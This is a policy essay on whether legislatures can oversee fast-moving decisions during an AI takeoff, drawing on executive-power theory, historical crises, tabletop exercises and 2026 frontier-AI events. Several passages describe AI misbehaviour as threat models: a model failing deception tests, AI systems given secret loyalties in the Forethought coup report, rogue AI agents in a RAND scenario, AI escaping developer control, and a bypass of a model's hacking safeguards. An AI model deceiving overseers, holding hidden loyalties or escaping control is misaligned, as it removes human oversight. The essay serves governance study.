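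By the time Congress debated the project, there might be little left to decide. If the president let it run for three weeks and the armed forces began to depend on the new system, voting against the original decision would mean weakening the country's defences. Rozenshtein expects that each operation completed before Congress can respond will set a precedent for the next. Legislators could still change what happened afterwards, for example by refusing to fund the next model, but they couldn't recall a leaked system or reassure a rival that had already begun to retaliate.

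Fear of a rival country makes every day of debate seem risky. Scheuerman notes that supporters of the New Deal argued in the 1930s that Congress should give Roosevelt more authority over trade because the leaders of competing countries could act promptly. Rozenshtein expects officials to make the same argument about China, and to add that openness would help the enemy.

If the rival is two months behind and the project pauses while Congress acts, a law that takes 13 days, like the 2008 bank rescue, uses up about a fifth of the lead. A 13-month delay would be more than six times as long as the lead itself. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against ordinary legislation but a much weaker one against emergency legislation. The argument also depends on the two-month estimate, which Congress would get from intelligence agencies that answer to the president.

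### Does Congress have a real choice?

Posner and Vermeule think that Congress will hand over power in a serious crisis almost regardless of what its members want. They take the idea from Carl Schmitt, an authoritarian German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s, but use only his practical claim that legislatures and courts "come too late". Before a crisis, nobody knows who would gain from preparing for it, so no group in Congress pushes hard for a bill. Once the crisis begins, Congress is too large and its procedures too elaborate to manage events. In their description, Congress then grants the president most, but not all, of what he asks for.

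Normally, legislators who dislike a proposal can win by doing nothing. In an emergency the public demands action, and the president's plan is usually the only one people have heard of. Party leaders fear being blamed if they delay it and disaster follows. But haste doesn't always favour the president, because the side more impatient for a deal has to make concessions, and the public often blames presidents most. After the attacks of 2001, the White House asked for open-ended authority to prevent terrorism, and Congress limited it to those connected with the attacks. Yet the law let the administration make the most important choice, whether to treat al-Qaeda's members as criminals or as enemy combatants.

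Courts tend to act even later. The Supreme Court did not rule on the president's powers against terrorism until 2004. Posner and Vermeule point out that even its bolder decisions in 2006 and 2008 gave detainees more legal process without ordering anyone's release. Critics object that law constrains presidents more than Posner and Vermeule suggest, because officials usually follow it even when nobody would catch them breaking it.

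The theory fits some AI decisions much better than others. In September 2008, doing nothing meant watching the markets fall, so Congress came under pressure to act. If Congress does nothing about the self-automating project, the research continues and the public may not notice an emergency, so legislators would feel little pressure to hand over new powers. If the president needed a new law to stop the project, opponents could block the bill in the usual way. The theory would fit far better after a visible disaster. If an AI system had shut down hospitals across several states, frightened voters would demand that someone take charge, and Congress would probably grant most of what the White House asked for.

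Posner and Vermeule are not very worried by this. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that politics and public opinion now restrain presidents more than the law does. According to a review in Law & Liberty, they think these forces "at least block the most lurid forms of executive abuse". They call the fear that presidents will become dictators "tyrannophobia", the University of Chicago Magazine reports. When Stern (2011) asked whether everyone was unnecessarily anxious about executive power, Vermeule replied that many people were.

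Posner and Vermeule's best evidence is the contrast between two crises under the same president. After 2001, the Bush administration claimed constitutional powers that would let it defy statutes. In 2008, it asked Congress for authority and accepted the answer. Posner and Vermeule attribute this change mainly to two causes. The administration had lost popularity and credibility over the war in Iraq, the abuse of prisoners and its response to Hurricane Katrina, and the bank rescue raised the more divisive question of who would pay. They reject the idea that differences in the law explain the change.

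That restraint took seven years to build up. In a fast takeoff, a president might make every important decision before losing any support over the first one. Having to answer for a decision later would make the president more cautious only if the president believed that the public would find out and that its opinion would still matter by then.

### Is urgency a reason to drop the rules?

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry thinks people have too readily accepted the argument that war moves too fast for Congress. She wrote in 2002 that American officials had spent fifty years saying nuclear war would happen in "a matter of minutes", and had used this to excuse bypassing Congress even for much smaller wars. Presidents who could start a nuclear war on their own authority saw little point in asking permission to invade Panama. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S.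 constitution and democracy* (2014) compares the government she thinks this produced to a three-handed poker game in which one player holds all the high cards. Similarly, a president with an AI system that could disable another country's power stations might see asking Congress about ordinary military uses of AI as a formality.

Scarry tested the argument against 11 September 2001. By her timeline, air traffic controllers heard a hijacker say "we have some planes" 81 minutes before Flight 77 hit the Pentagon, and a passenger phoned the Justice Department 20 minutes before the crash. Three fighters took off from Virginia, first flew towards New York, and reached Washington after the crash. The 9/11 Commission later dated the crash eight minutes earlier and found that air-defence staff learned only about three minutes before it that Flight 77 was missing. The military therefore knew less than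 Scarry assumed. But the Commission's finding supports her doubts about centralised defence, because the executive branch already had the information and hadn't passed it to the people who needed it.

*Who Defended the Country* emphasises that the only successful defence on September 11 came from the passengers of Flight 93. They learned by phone about the other planes, took a vote and attacked the hijackers, and the plane crashed in Pennsylvania. They deliberated in minutes, but they were a small group in one place who all faced the same danger. The closest equivalent in the self-automating project would be its researchers, who could see the test results and refuse to start the next training run. The example is less helpful for Congress, whose 535 members would not have seen those results.

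In *Democracy Won't Help*, the legal scholar Paul Kahn makes a different objection. He argues that presidents are more exposed than Congress or the public to pressure from international organisations and foreign leaders, and that requiring a declaration of war for every risky deployment would make it harder to stop a genocide. AI could produce a similar situation. If China offered to pause its project in return for an American pause, the president could start negotiating that afternoon. Requiring a vote before any talks could waste the best chance of slowing down.

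The legal scholar Stephen Holmes accepts that speed matters and argues that it is a reason to follow rules (*In Case of Emergency*, 2009). He was responding to officials who claimed that they could fight terrorism only if they were free of legal limits. Holmes had watched two nurses hurry in to give his unconscious daughter a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and did it again. They took the extra seconds because people in a hurry make fatal mistakes. Holmes also cites intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two-thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

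Unlike the injuries that hospitals treat again and again, a new kind of attack or a fast takeoff has no precedent. But Holmes argues that the people responding to it will be as fallible as ever. They will panic, concentrate on one danger and miss another, and be slow to admit mistakes. He also argues that advocates of executive discretion confuse urgent threats with new ones. An urgent but familiar threat calls for a fixed instruction, such as washing your hands, while a new threat that will last calls for a rule about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. Holmes thinks that secrecy and speed may be justified when officials are carrying out a policy, but probably not when they are deciding what it should be.

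Some AI decisions would suit this approach well. If a company discovers that someone is copying a model's weights, it should cut the connection at once without consulting the president. The ambiguous deception tests are harder because they need a second opinion. Holmes was writing about a terrorist threat that he expected to last for decades, whereas a fast takeoff would be both new and urgent. A president with nine days to decide could not wait eleven weeks for a review like METR's, though outside testers already working inside the company might be able to answer in time.

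Holmes's argument weakens the claim that an emergency leaves no alternative to one person's judgement, which is what usually persuades legislators to let the executive decide. But the argument doesn't return any power to Congress by itself, because the executive could write all the rules and check its own compliance.

### How AI could strengthen a president

The arguments so far assume a president who depends on human staff. Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could change that, and thinks all five are possible with technology that exists now or is a few years away.

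The first is a steady supply of emergencies. Past emergencies eventually ended, and extraordinary powers then became harder to justify. If AI lets foreign attackers strike at any time, the threat never clearly ends. Rozenshtein imagines a cyberattack that is over in 48 hours, while the surveillance the president ordered in response stays in place in case of another.

AI would also allow much stricter enforcement of existing laws. Prosecutors ignore most minor offences because they lack the staff to pursue them, and Congress set many penalties assuming this would be so. A president with automated surveillance could pursue every violation without asking Congress for a new law. During a takeoff, the president could use existing laws against anyone who published even harmless details of an AI project.

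The third change is that the government could use AI to send every voter a different message at almost no cost. American courts have placed no clear limit on how much the government may say in its own voice. This is a particular problem for Posner and Vermeule's argument, which relies on public opinion to restrain presidents, because a president who could shape that opinion would have less to fear from it.

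The fourth reason is the double black box, together with the speed of automated operations. The last is the president's control over the executive branch. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues, and officials can delay or quietly reinterpret orders on the rest. Rozenshtein suggests training an AI model on a president's speeches and decisions, then using it to check every government memo against what the president would probably want. This would make the slow, divided executive that Scheuerman describes much more like the single person Hamilton described.

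Rozenshtein presents these ideas as a first draft, and there is little evidence that AI can control a bureaucracy. His main real example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration project to cut federal spending, used an AI model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Sorting emails is much simpler than directing some 400 agencies. Putting such systems into every office would also probably take longer than a fast takeoff would allow. But a president could equip a small White House staff much sooner, and that staff would be handling the decisions about AI anyway.

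*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, goes further and argues that a leader needs far fewer people to cooperate if AI systems can do their jobs. Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey them, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Those people can refuse, and a leader who expects them to refuse may not give the order.

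The report describes three ways this could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Insiders could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, including military ones. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons. A fast takeoff would make the third easier because the leading project could pull far ahead of everyone else in months.

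The same reasoning applies to decisions that fall well short of a coup. Suppose the president wants the self-automating project to continue despite the deception tests. Some human researchers might resign, demand more tests or call a senator. If AI systems do the research, the president may need agreement from only a chief executive and a few managers. Congress would also have fewer researchers to call as witnesses.

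The report is as much about company leaders as about presidents. The head of an AI company would be well placed to give a model a secret loyalty, since the company trains it, and could have exclusive access to a system before the government knew it existed. Whether power passed to the White House or to the company would depend on who controlled the computers, the weights and the instructions to the model. The president commands the army and has legal authority, but might need the company's engineers to use the system. The two sides might therefore prefer to share control rather than fight over it.

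*AI 2027* illustrates how company leaders and officials could share these decisions. In its scenario, they sit on a joint Oversight Committee, which hears the researchers' warning about the new system. The story has two endings. In one, the project races on with the system and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the project slows down and the committee ends up controlling superintelligent systems. Its members could then probably take over the world without anyone else's help, and are held back largely by their own scruples and their distrust of one another.

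The story's committee illustrates the kind of council that Hamilton feared. It has few enough members for one to win over the rest, each can blame the others for a bad decision, and voters can't remove the ones who work for the company. But the committee is fictional, so the story isn't evidence that a real one would form or behave this way.

### Who would resist?

Many people would lose if a handful of officials took control of advanced AI, and would have good reason to resist, including legislators in both parties, judges, state governors, generals, competing AI companies and their investors, and allied governments. Members of Congress don't always support a president of their own party. In Posner and Vermeule's own cases, House Republicans rebelled against the Bush administration over surveillance powers in 2001 and over the bank rescue in 2008. Opponents of an AI project would also have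 leverage for as long as it still needed people to run its power stations, repair its data centres and supply its chips.

Using this leverage takes information and time. When the House rejected the bank rescue, members had known about the Treasury's plan for nine days and had heard from angry voters. If the decision to continue the self-automating project were secret, neither legislators nor voters would know there was anything to oppose. Some of those who stood to lose might also hesitate. A rival company might hope for a government contract, and legislators from the president's party might trust the White House more than they trusted China. If they waited until the project could manage with far fewer human workers, they would already have lost one of their strongest means of resisting.

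## What happened when leaders had to decide quickly in the past?

No government has faced a fast AI takeoff, so the nearest evidence comes from past emergencies and from exercises in which people act out an AI crisis. In the Manhattan Project, for example, a few officials secretly developed a decisive technology, the first atomic bombs, during the Second World War, and they needed Congress to pay for it.

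### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace what British scientists had learned about atomic weapons. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to come back to him before starting production. By the end of the year broad policy was mainly up to five people, of whom only Wallace held elected office. The others, according to Atomic Archive, were Bush, the chemist James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff.

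At first the War Department paid for the Manhattan Project with money Congress had approved for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 officials thought the project was moving too slowly and feared Germany was ahead. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told the leaders of the House and the Senate about the bomb and asked them to hide the money and discourage debate. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight members knew what it was for. One senator got a phone call about the secret meeting an hour beforehand and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody had asked about the item.

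Other members of Congress could tell that something was going on. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, and some of them had talked to their representatives. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's under secretary, Patterson (1945), warned him of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Patterson had just told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the department had spent $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

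Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military spending, was harder to satisfy. He had been asking to visit the project for a year, and now he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel that he did not know what the project was either. The House was about to debate the department's funding request, so Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would keep Engel quiet for a while. Engel eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The general in charge wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises readers to be skeptical of the general's stories.

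Harry Truman had also tried to look into the Manhattan Project, as a senator investigating wartime waste. Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but learned almost nothing about the bomb until Roosevelt died in April, less than four months before the attack on Hiroshima. The committee that advised him on using the bomb included no sitting member of Congress. About 70 scientists on the project signed a petition asking him to give Japan a public chance to surrender first, but it did not reach him in time.

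Few legislators took part because the project was secret, and leaders of both parties agreed to the secrecy. The project lasted about three years, so there was ample time to brief a committee. Wider knowledge might not have changed the outcome, since the country was at war and Engel mostly wanted to know whether the army was wasting money. But Congress never had the chance to discuss whether or how to use the weapon.

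Hiding the project also took enormous effort, including more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood 2014) and wartime censorship of the press. A government would probably find it harder to hide an AI project for three years, but in a fast takeoff it might need to do so for only a few weeks. Congress would also have less leverage than it had in 1945. Engel got his cost breakdown because the War Department needed a vote from Congress, but an AI company funded by private investment doesn't need one.

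### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis was much shorter. On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He called together about fifteen advisers, who became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. The group included the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence and the Treasury, the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the national security adviser and the attorney general, Kennedy's brother Robert, but no members of Congress.

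On the first day the advisers talked mostly about bombing. Kennedy said the United States would certainly destroy the missiles, but left open whether it would also attack airfields or invade. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a naval blockade that evening, but it took several days to win support. The advisers came to see that air strikes might miss some missiles and would kill Soviet soldiers, and that the Soviet Union might retaliate against West Berlin. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. On 19 October the group split into teams, which wrote the case for each option and criticised each other's papers. The president chose the blockade the next day.

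President Kennedy told congressional leaders about the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, two hours before he announced it on television. Richard Russell and William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate committees on the armed services and foreign relations, argued for an invasion instead. Decades later, Americans learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against invading troops. The senators' advice could therefore have led to nuclear war.

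The senators' reaction counts against the idea that consulting Congress makes a government more cautious, but they had only just heard the news, much like the ExComm when it first reacted six days earlier. They too might have changed their minds if they had spent a week on the problem. Legislators who first heard about the self-automating project an hour before a vote might likewise decide differently if they had more time.

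The advisers didn't decide how the crisis ended either. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of the ExComm opposed an open trade. Kennedy sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, and hid this promise from some members of the ExComm. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

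### The same crisis in 31 hours

If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, as in Forethought's thought experiment, its 13 days would have become 31 hours. Kennedy would have had about ten hours, instead of four days, to settle on a blockade, and congressional leaders would have heard about it twelve minutes before the public did. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain, who mistakenly believed that war had begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

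Robert Kennedy believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a riskier choice in the Cuban missile crisis. The first day's discussion is good evidence for his view, because at that point the president and most of his advisers expected to bomb Cuba.

The advisers would still have enough time if people and institutions sped up too, but Forethought expects both to lag behind technology. One of its examples is the approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 in the United States. The regulator's advisers held their key meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Dropping that rule would leave outsiders less time to prepare and attend. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it does today, it would advance as much during a 15-day notice period as it now does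 in five months. Forethought expects very capable AI advisers to help with decisions, but not to remove delays like this one.

A crisis during a takeoff might not run ten times faster, though. In 1962 the pressure came mainly from construction work on the missile sites and from the risk that the Soviet Union would find out what the Americans knew. Khrushchev also needed time to read messages and make up his mind, and two leaders negotiating about AI would be just as slow. But an AI system could keep improving while they talked, so an offer might be out of date within days.

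The Cuban missile crisis is a single case, and it ended well partly through luck. It shows that a group's first choice can be far more dangerous than the one it reaches after four days of argument. We can't conclude from it that more time is always safer, because some of the missiles became ready to fire while the ExComm was talking. Robert Kennedy also had a stake in how the story was told, and recordings of the meetings show that he was more willing to attack in the first days than his memoir suggests.

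Secrecy helped Kennedy take his time. If a newspaper had reported the missiles on 17 October, he would have had to respond to Khrushchev and to an alarmed public while he still favoured bombing. A president with ambiguous test results from the self-automating project could make the same case for keeping them secret for a few days. That argument is reasonable for a few days but much weaker for secrecy as long as the Manhattan Project's three years. It also no longer applies once the president has settled on a course.

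### Oppositions in the first months of Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic allows a broader comparison because many parliaments faced the same emergency at almost the same time. In *Opposition in times of crisis*, Louwerse and colleagues studied parliamentary debates in Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom during the first six months of 2020. They coded opposition parties' statements about the government's actions and measured how positive or negative they were.

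Opposition parties were relatively positive at first, much as the public rallied behind governments, but became more critical as the first wave of infections receded. Among the larger opposition parties, those with a lot of experience in government were more positive than those without it, perhaps because they knew how hard the decisions were or expected to make similar ones soon.

So the opposition was mildest when governments were making their biggest and least informed choices. That would be a serious problem in a fast takeoff, where the first few weeks might matter most. But the study measured tone, and a politician can speak politely in a debate while winning changes to a bill. Some of the early support was probably sensible too, since a lockdown was hard to oppose in March 2020 without knowing how dangerous the virus was. The study covered only four countries, all with parliamentary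 systems, so its findings may not apply to the United States.

Events in Britain after the study period fit the same pattern. About 55 of the governing party's MPs voted against new restrictions in December 2020, and about a hundred a year later, though the government won both votes. The rebels had had months to read the evidence, hear from their constituents and find one another, which is a large part of what deliberation requires.

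### Rehearsals for an AI crisis

Governments have not yet had to manage a crisis like the self-automating project, but officials have practised for similar ones. RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations in its "Day After" series, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Each takes about two hours. In many, ten to sixteen people play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who prepare advice for the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

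*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents that no one controls, and that these agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven from the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. The officials' agencies included the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and the intelligence agencies.

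The players most wanted to know who had attacked, because the possible answers called for opposite responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down computer networks. Some steps made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In every run, the players also wanted to shut down infected machines but realised that the government had little ability to do so. Once they knew about the rogue agents, they looked for ways to hit back, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

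Players discussed the public in two of the four runs, mostly as people who might panic or who needed the right message. Some players wanted to ask citizens to destroy dangerous machines, but others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed. Players in two runs also raised civil rights concerns when they discussed building shutdown switches into products. Congress does not appear in the report.

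RAND put the players on a committee that advises the president and gave them two hours, so they had no legislator to consult and little reason to discuss whether the president had the legal power to do what they recommended. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that real officials would forget about Congress. The exercise is better evidence of what its designers considered a realistic meeting. But if officials practise for an AI crisis only in meetings like this, they may find it natural to leave legislators out when a real crisis begins.

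Another RAND exercise is better evidence of how urgency affects procedure. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs in which players heard that China had started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year. They then learned that an American company claimed to have built it already and wanted the government's support. Players who thought the first country to get there would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity leaned towards an agreement with China. Their willingness to bypass the usual steps therefore depended heavily on how much time they thought they had, and they couldn't easily check the technical claims behind that judgement.

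European officials had similar trouble establishing the facts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials per session played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. Because the players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous its model was.

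People may act more boldly in an exercise than they would in office, since nobody gets hurt. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game held in Paris for former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which the team playing the United States blocked all exports of computer chips to China within about an hour. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. A real cabinet would probably have taken longer and heard from chip companies first.

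Legislators sometimes take part in war games. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes one played by members and staff of two House committees in July 2026, in which China held a military exercise around Taiwan while AI-assisted cyberattacks hit American ports, railways and airports. The players had to choose which networks to defend first and judge whether moving American forces would deter China or make things worse. Those are mostly decisions for the executive. Practising them should help legislators question officials later, but it does not replace rehearsing their own job, such as deciding within 48 hours whether to approve a new emergency power.

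Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately worked through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The executives evidently expect a visible disaster to bring voters and legislators back into the debate over AI quickly.

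### Can officials answer for a decision afterwards?

If there isn't time to deliberate first, officials could act and then answer for what they did. Courts, inquiries and elections all judge officials' decisions after the fact, and sometimes they do it well.

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike that he feared would cut off supplies to the army. He reported to Congress the next day and invited it to act, but Congress neither approved nor cancelled the seizure. The steel companies went to court at once. A federal judge ruled against the government on 29 April, and the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills the same day.

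That was fast for the Supreme Court, and the ruling did limit the president. It worked because the companies had a right to sue, Truman obeyed, and he could return the mills, which had kept making steel with much the same workers and managers. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it does today, 55 days would bring about 18 months' worth of progress at today's rate. A court that ruled on the self-automating project after 55 days could order the government to return the company's computers, but it could not restore the situation in which the government had made its choice.

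Inquiries usually take years. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 but didn't set up its main inquiry until 2009. The inquiry reported in 2016, nine years after Tony Blair, the prime minister responsible, had left office. It concluded that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options. The Church Committee also started late. In 1975 it began investigating abuses by US intelligence agencies that went back decades, but it was more useful because it led Congress to create permanent committees to oversee those agencies. Inquiries like these can improve later decisions, provided that leaders still have the chance to make them.

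American elections come on fixed dates, whatever is happening. The last federal elections were on 3 November 2026, and the next are on 7 November 2028. If AI systems had taken over all AI research the day after the 2026 vote, and progress had followed the 17-month calculation based on Chan and colleagues' model, AI would be advancing ten times as fast by April 2028. Americans would not vote for a new Congress or president for another seven months, and a president in a second term could not run again.

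Parliamentary systems can react sooner. In May 1940 the British House of Commons spent two days debating a failed military campaign in Norway that newspapers had already reported. The government won the vote, but so many of its own supporters rebelled or abstained that Neville Chamberlain resigned as prime minister two days later. A legislature can therefore hold a leader to account within a week, even in wartime, if its members know what went wrong and have the power to act on it.

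Voters often don't know what their leaders agreed to in a crisis. Americans elected a new Congress nine days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, without knowing that Kennedy had promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. They could reward him for standing firm without being able to judge the bargain he had made.

Having to answer for a decision can make officials more careful, but in the missile crisis it also put pressure on President Kennedy to act. Robert Kennedy recalled telling his brother that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing about the missiles, and the president agreed. A president who expected voters to punish hesitation towards China more than recklessness with AI would have a political reason to let the self-automating project continue.

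All these forms of accountability assume that someone can still put things right, punish the people responsible or do better next time. An irreversible decision rules out the first and can rule out the others. After Hiroshima, Congress held months of public hearings on atomic energy, and in 1946 it passed a law that put the development of nuclear weapons under a civilian commission. This deliberation affected later weapons, but it could not undo the deaths from the first bombs.

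Holding officials accountable afterwards works best when their mistakes leave courts and legislatures intact. If the self-automating project produced a system that escaped its developers' control, Congress might have no later chance to take charge, and punishing the officials would not restore control. If the decision left a few people in command of far more capable AI than anyone else had, they might be able to block the hearing, ignore the court or influence the election.

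Officials who have no time for a public debate can still prefer the option that leaves more for others to decide. Part of the appeal of Kennedy's blockade was that he could still order an air strike a few days later, whereas he could not have undone a strike. Stopping the self-automating project for two weeks would have a similar advantage over letting it run, because Congress could allow it to resume. But the rival might use those weeks to catch up, and in a fast takeoff even a short lead could be permanent.

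## Who made the main decisions about frontier AI in 2026?

AI progress was fast in 2026, but no company had handed all of its research to AI systems, so the year is only a partial test of the argument about a takeoff. If the argument is right, milder versions of the problem should already have appeared, with executive officials acting first, Congress finding out late, and its objections changing little. This happened in June, when a letter from the Commerce Department led to two AI models going offline. Over the whole year, though, Congress had time to pass a law and didn't, and company leaders made several of the most important choices.

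These were the main decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time:

| Date | Decision | Who made it | Legal force | Congress's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Withhold a model that was unusually good at hacking | Anthropic | None | Private briefings |
| 2 June | Ask developers for up to 30 days' access before release | President Trump | Voluntary for companies | No vote needed |
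| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Binding | Five senators wrote a letter in August |
| Between summer and December | Ask companies to pause work that could break encryption | Trump administration | Apparently a request | Unclear |
| 29 September | Agree on internal controls and outside audits | Trump and six company leaders | "Morally binding" | The Speaker of the House attended the meeting |
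| 2–5 December | Tell the public about weaknesses in encryption | National Security Agency, Anthropic and OpenAI | None | A House hearing followed on the calendar |

### A voluntary order in June

In April Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Some people in Congress heard about this fairly early. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to a House committee's staff that month. GovExec (2026) reported in May that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, had briefed Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

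President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text and, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a new version on 2 June without a ceremony.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count, and the tests for this are classified. The order states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

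People inside and around the White House had argued about how strict the order should be, but none of them had to defend their position in public. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to David Sacks, an influential Trump adviser who by then worked from outside the White House. Some of the others wanted compulsory reviews, but Sacks kept them voluntary. An official at the National Economic Council pushed for the sentence about licences.

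The public could see just as little of the resulting framework. The 60 days ended on 1 August, but on 6 October *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still asking how much the industry had influenced the framework.

### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, and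 another American company had warned senior officials about it.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law and on a regulation meant to keep American technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers this use of them new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Lutnick assumed in his letter that the department already had power over remote access, but Congress was considering a bill to grant it that power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export control law unprecedented. Officials can evidently stretch old laws to restrain an AI company as well as to help one, although this letter restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic's research.

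The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic added new safeguards in the meantime. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued over the letter, but the government and the company settled the matter between themselves.

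Within days of the letter, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported that the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons for sending it. The article warned that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat.

Congress's most detailed response was a letter that five Democratic senators sent on 3 August 2026, 52 days after Lutnick's letter and 34 days after the controls had ended. They asked the administration which laws it was relying on, which officials made these decisions, and how a company could challenge one. Warner signed the letter even though he was one of the two senators the NSA had briefed on Mythos. He may already have known part of the answer, but if he didn't know who was in charge, few of his colleagues can have known.

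This was the year's clearest case of a few officials making a major decision while Congress watched. The decision was also easy to reverse. If the letter was a mistake, customers only lost access to two products for less than three weeks. A mistaken decision to let a dangerous system keep improving might be impossible to correct, and a reply from the Senate after 52 days would be little help.

### The September accord

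Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the 11 would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

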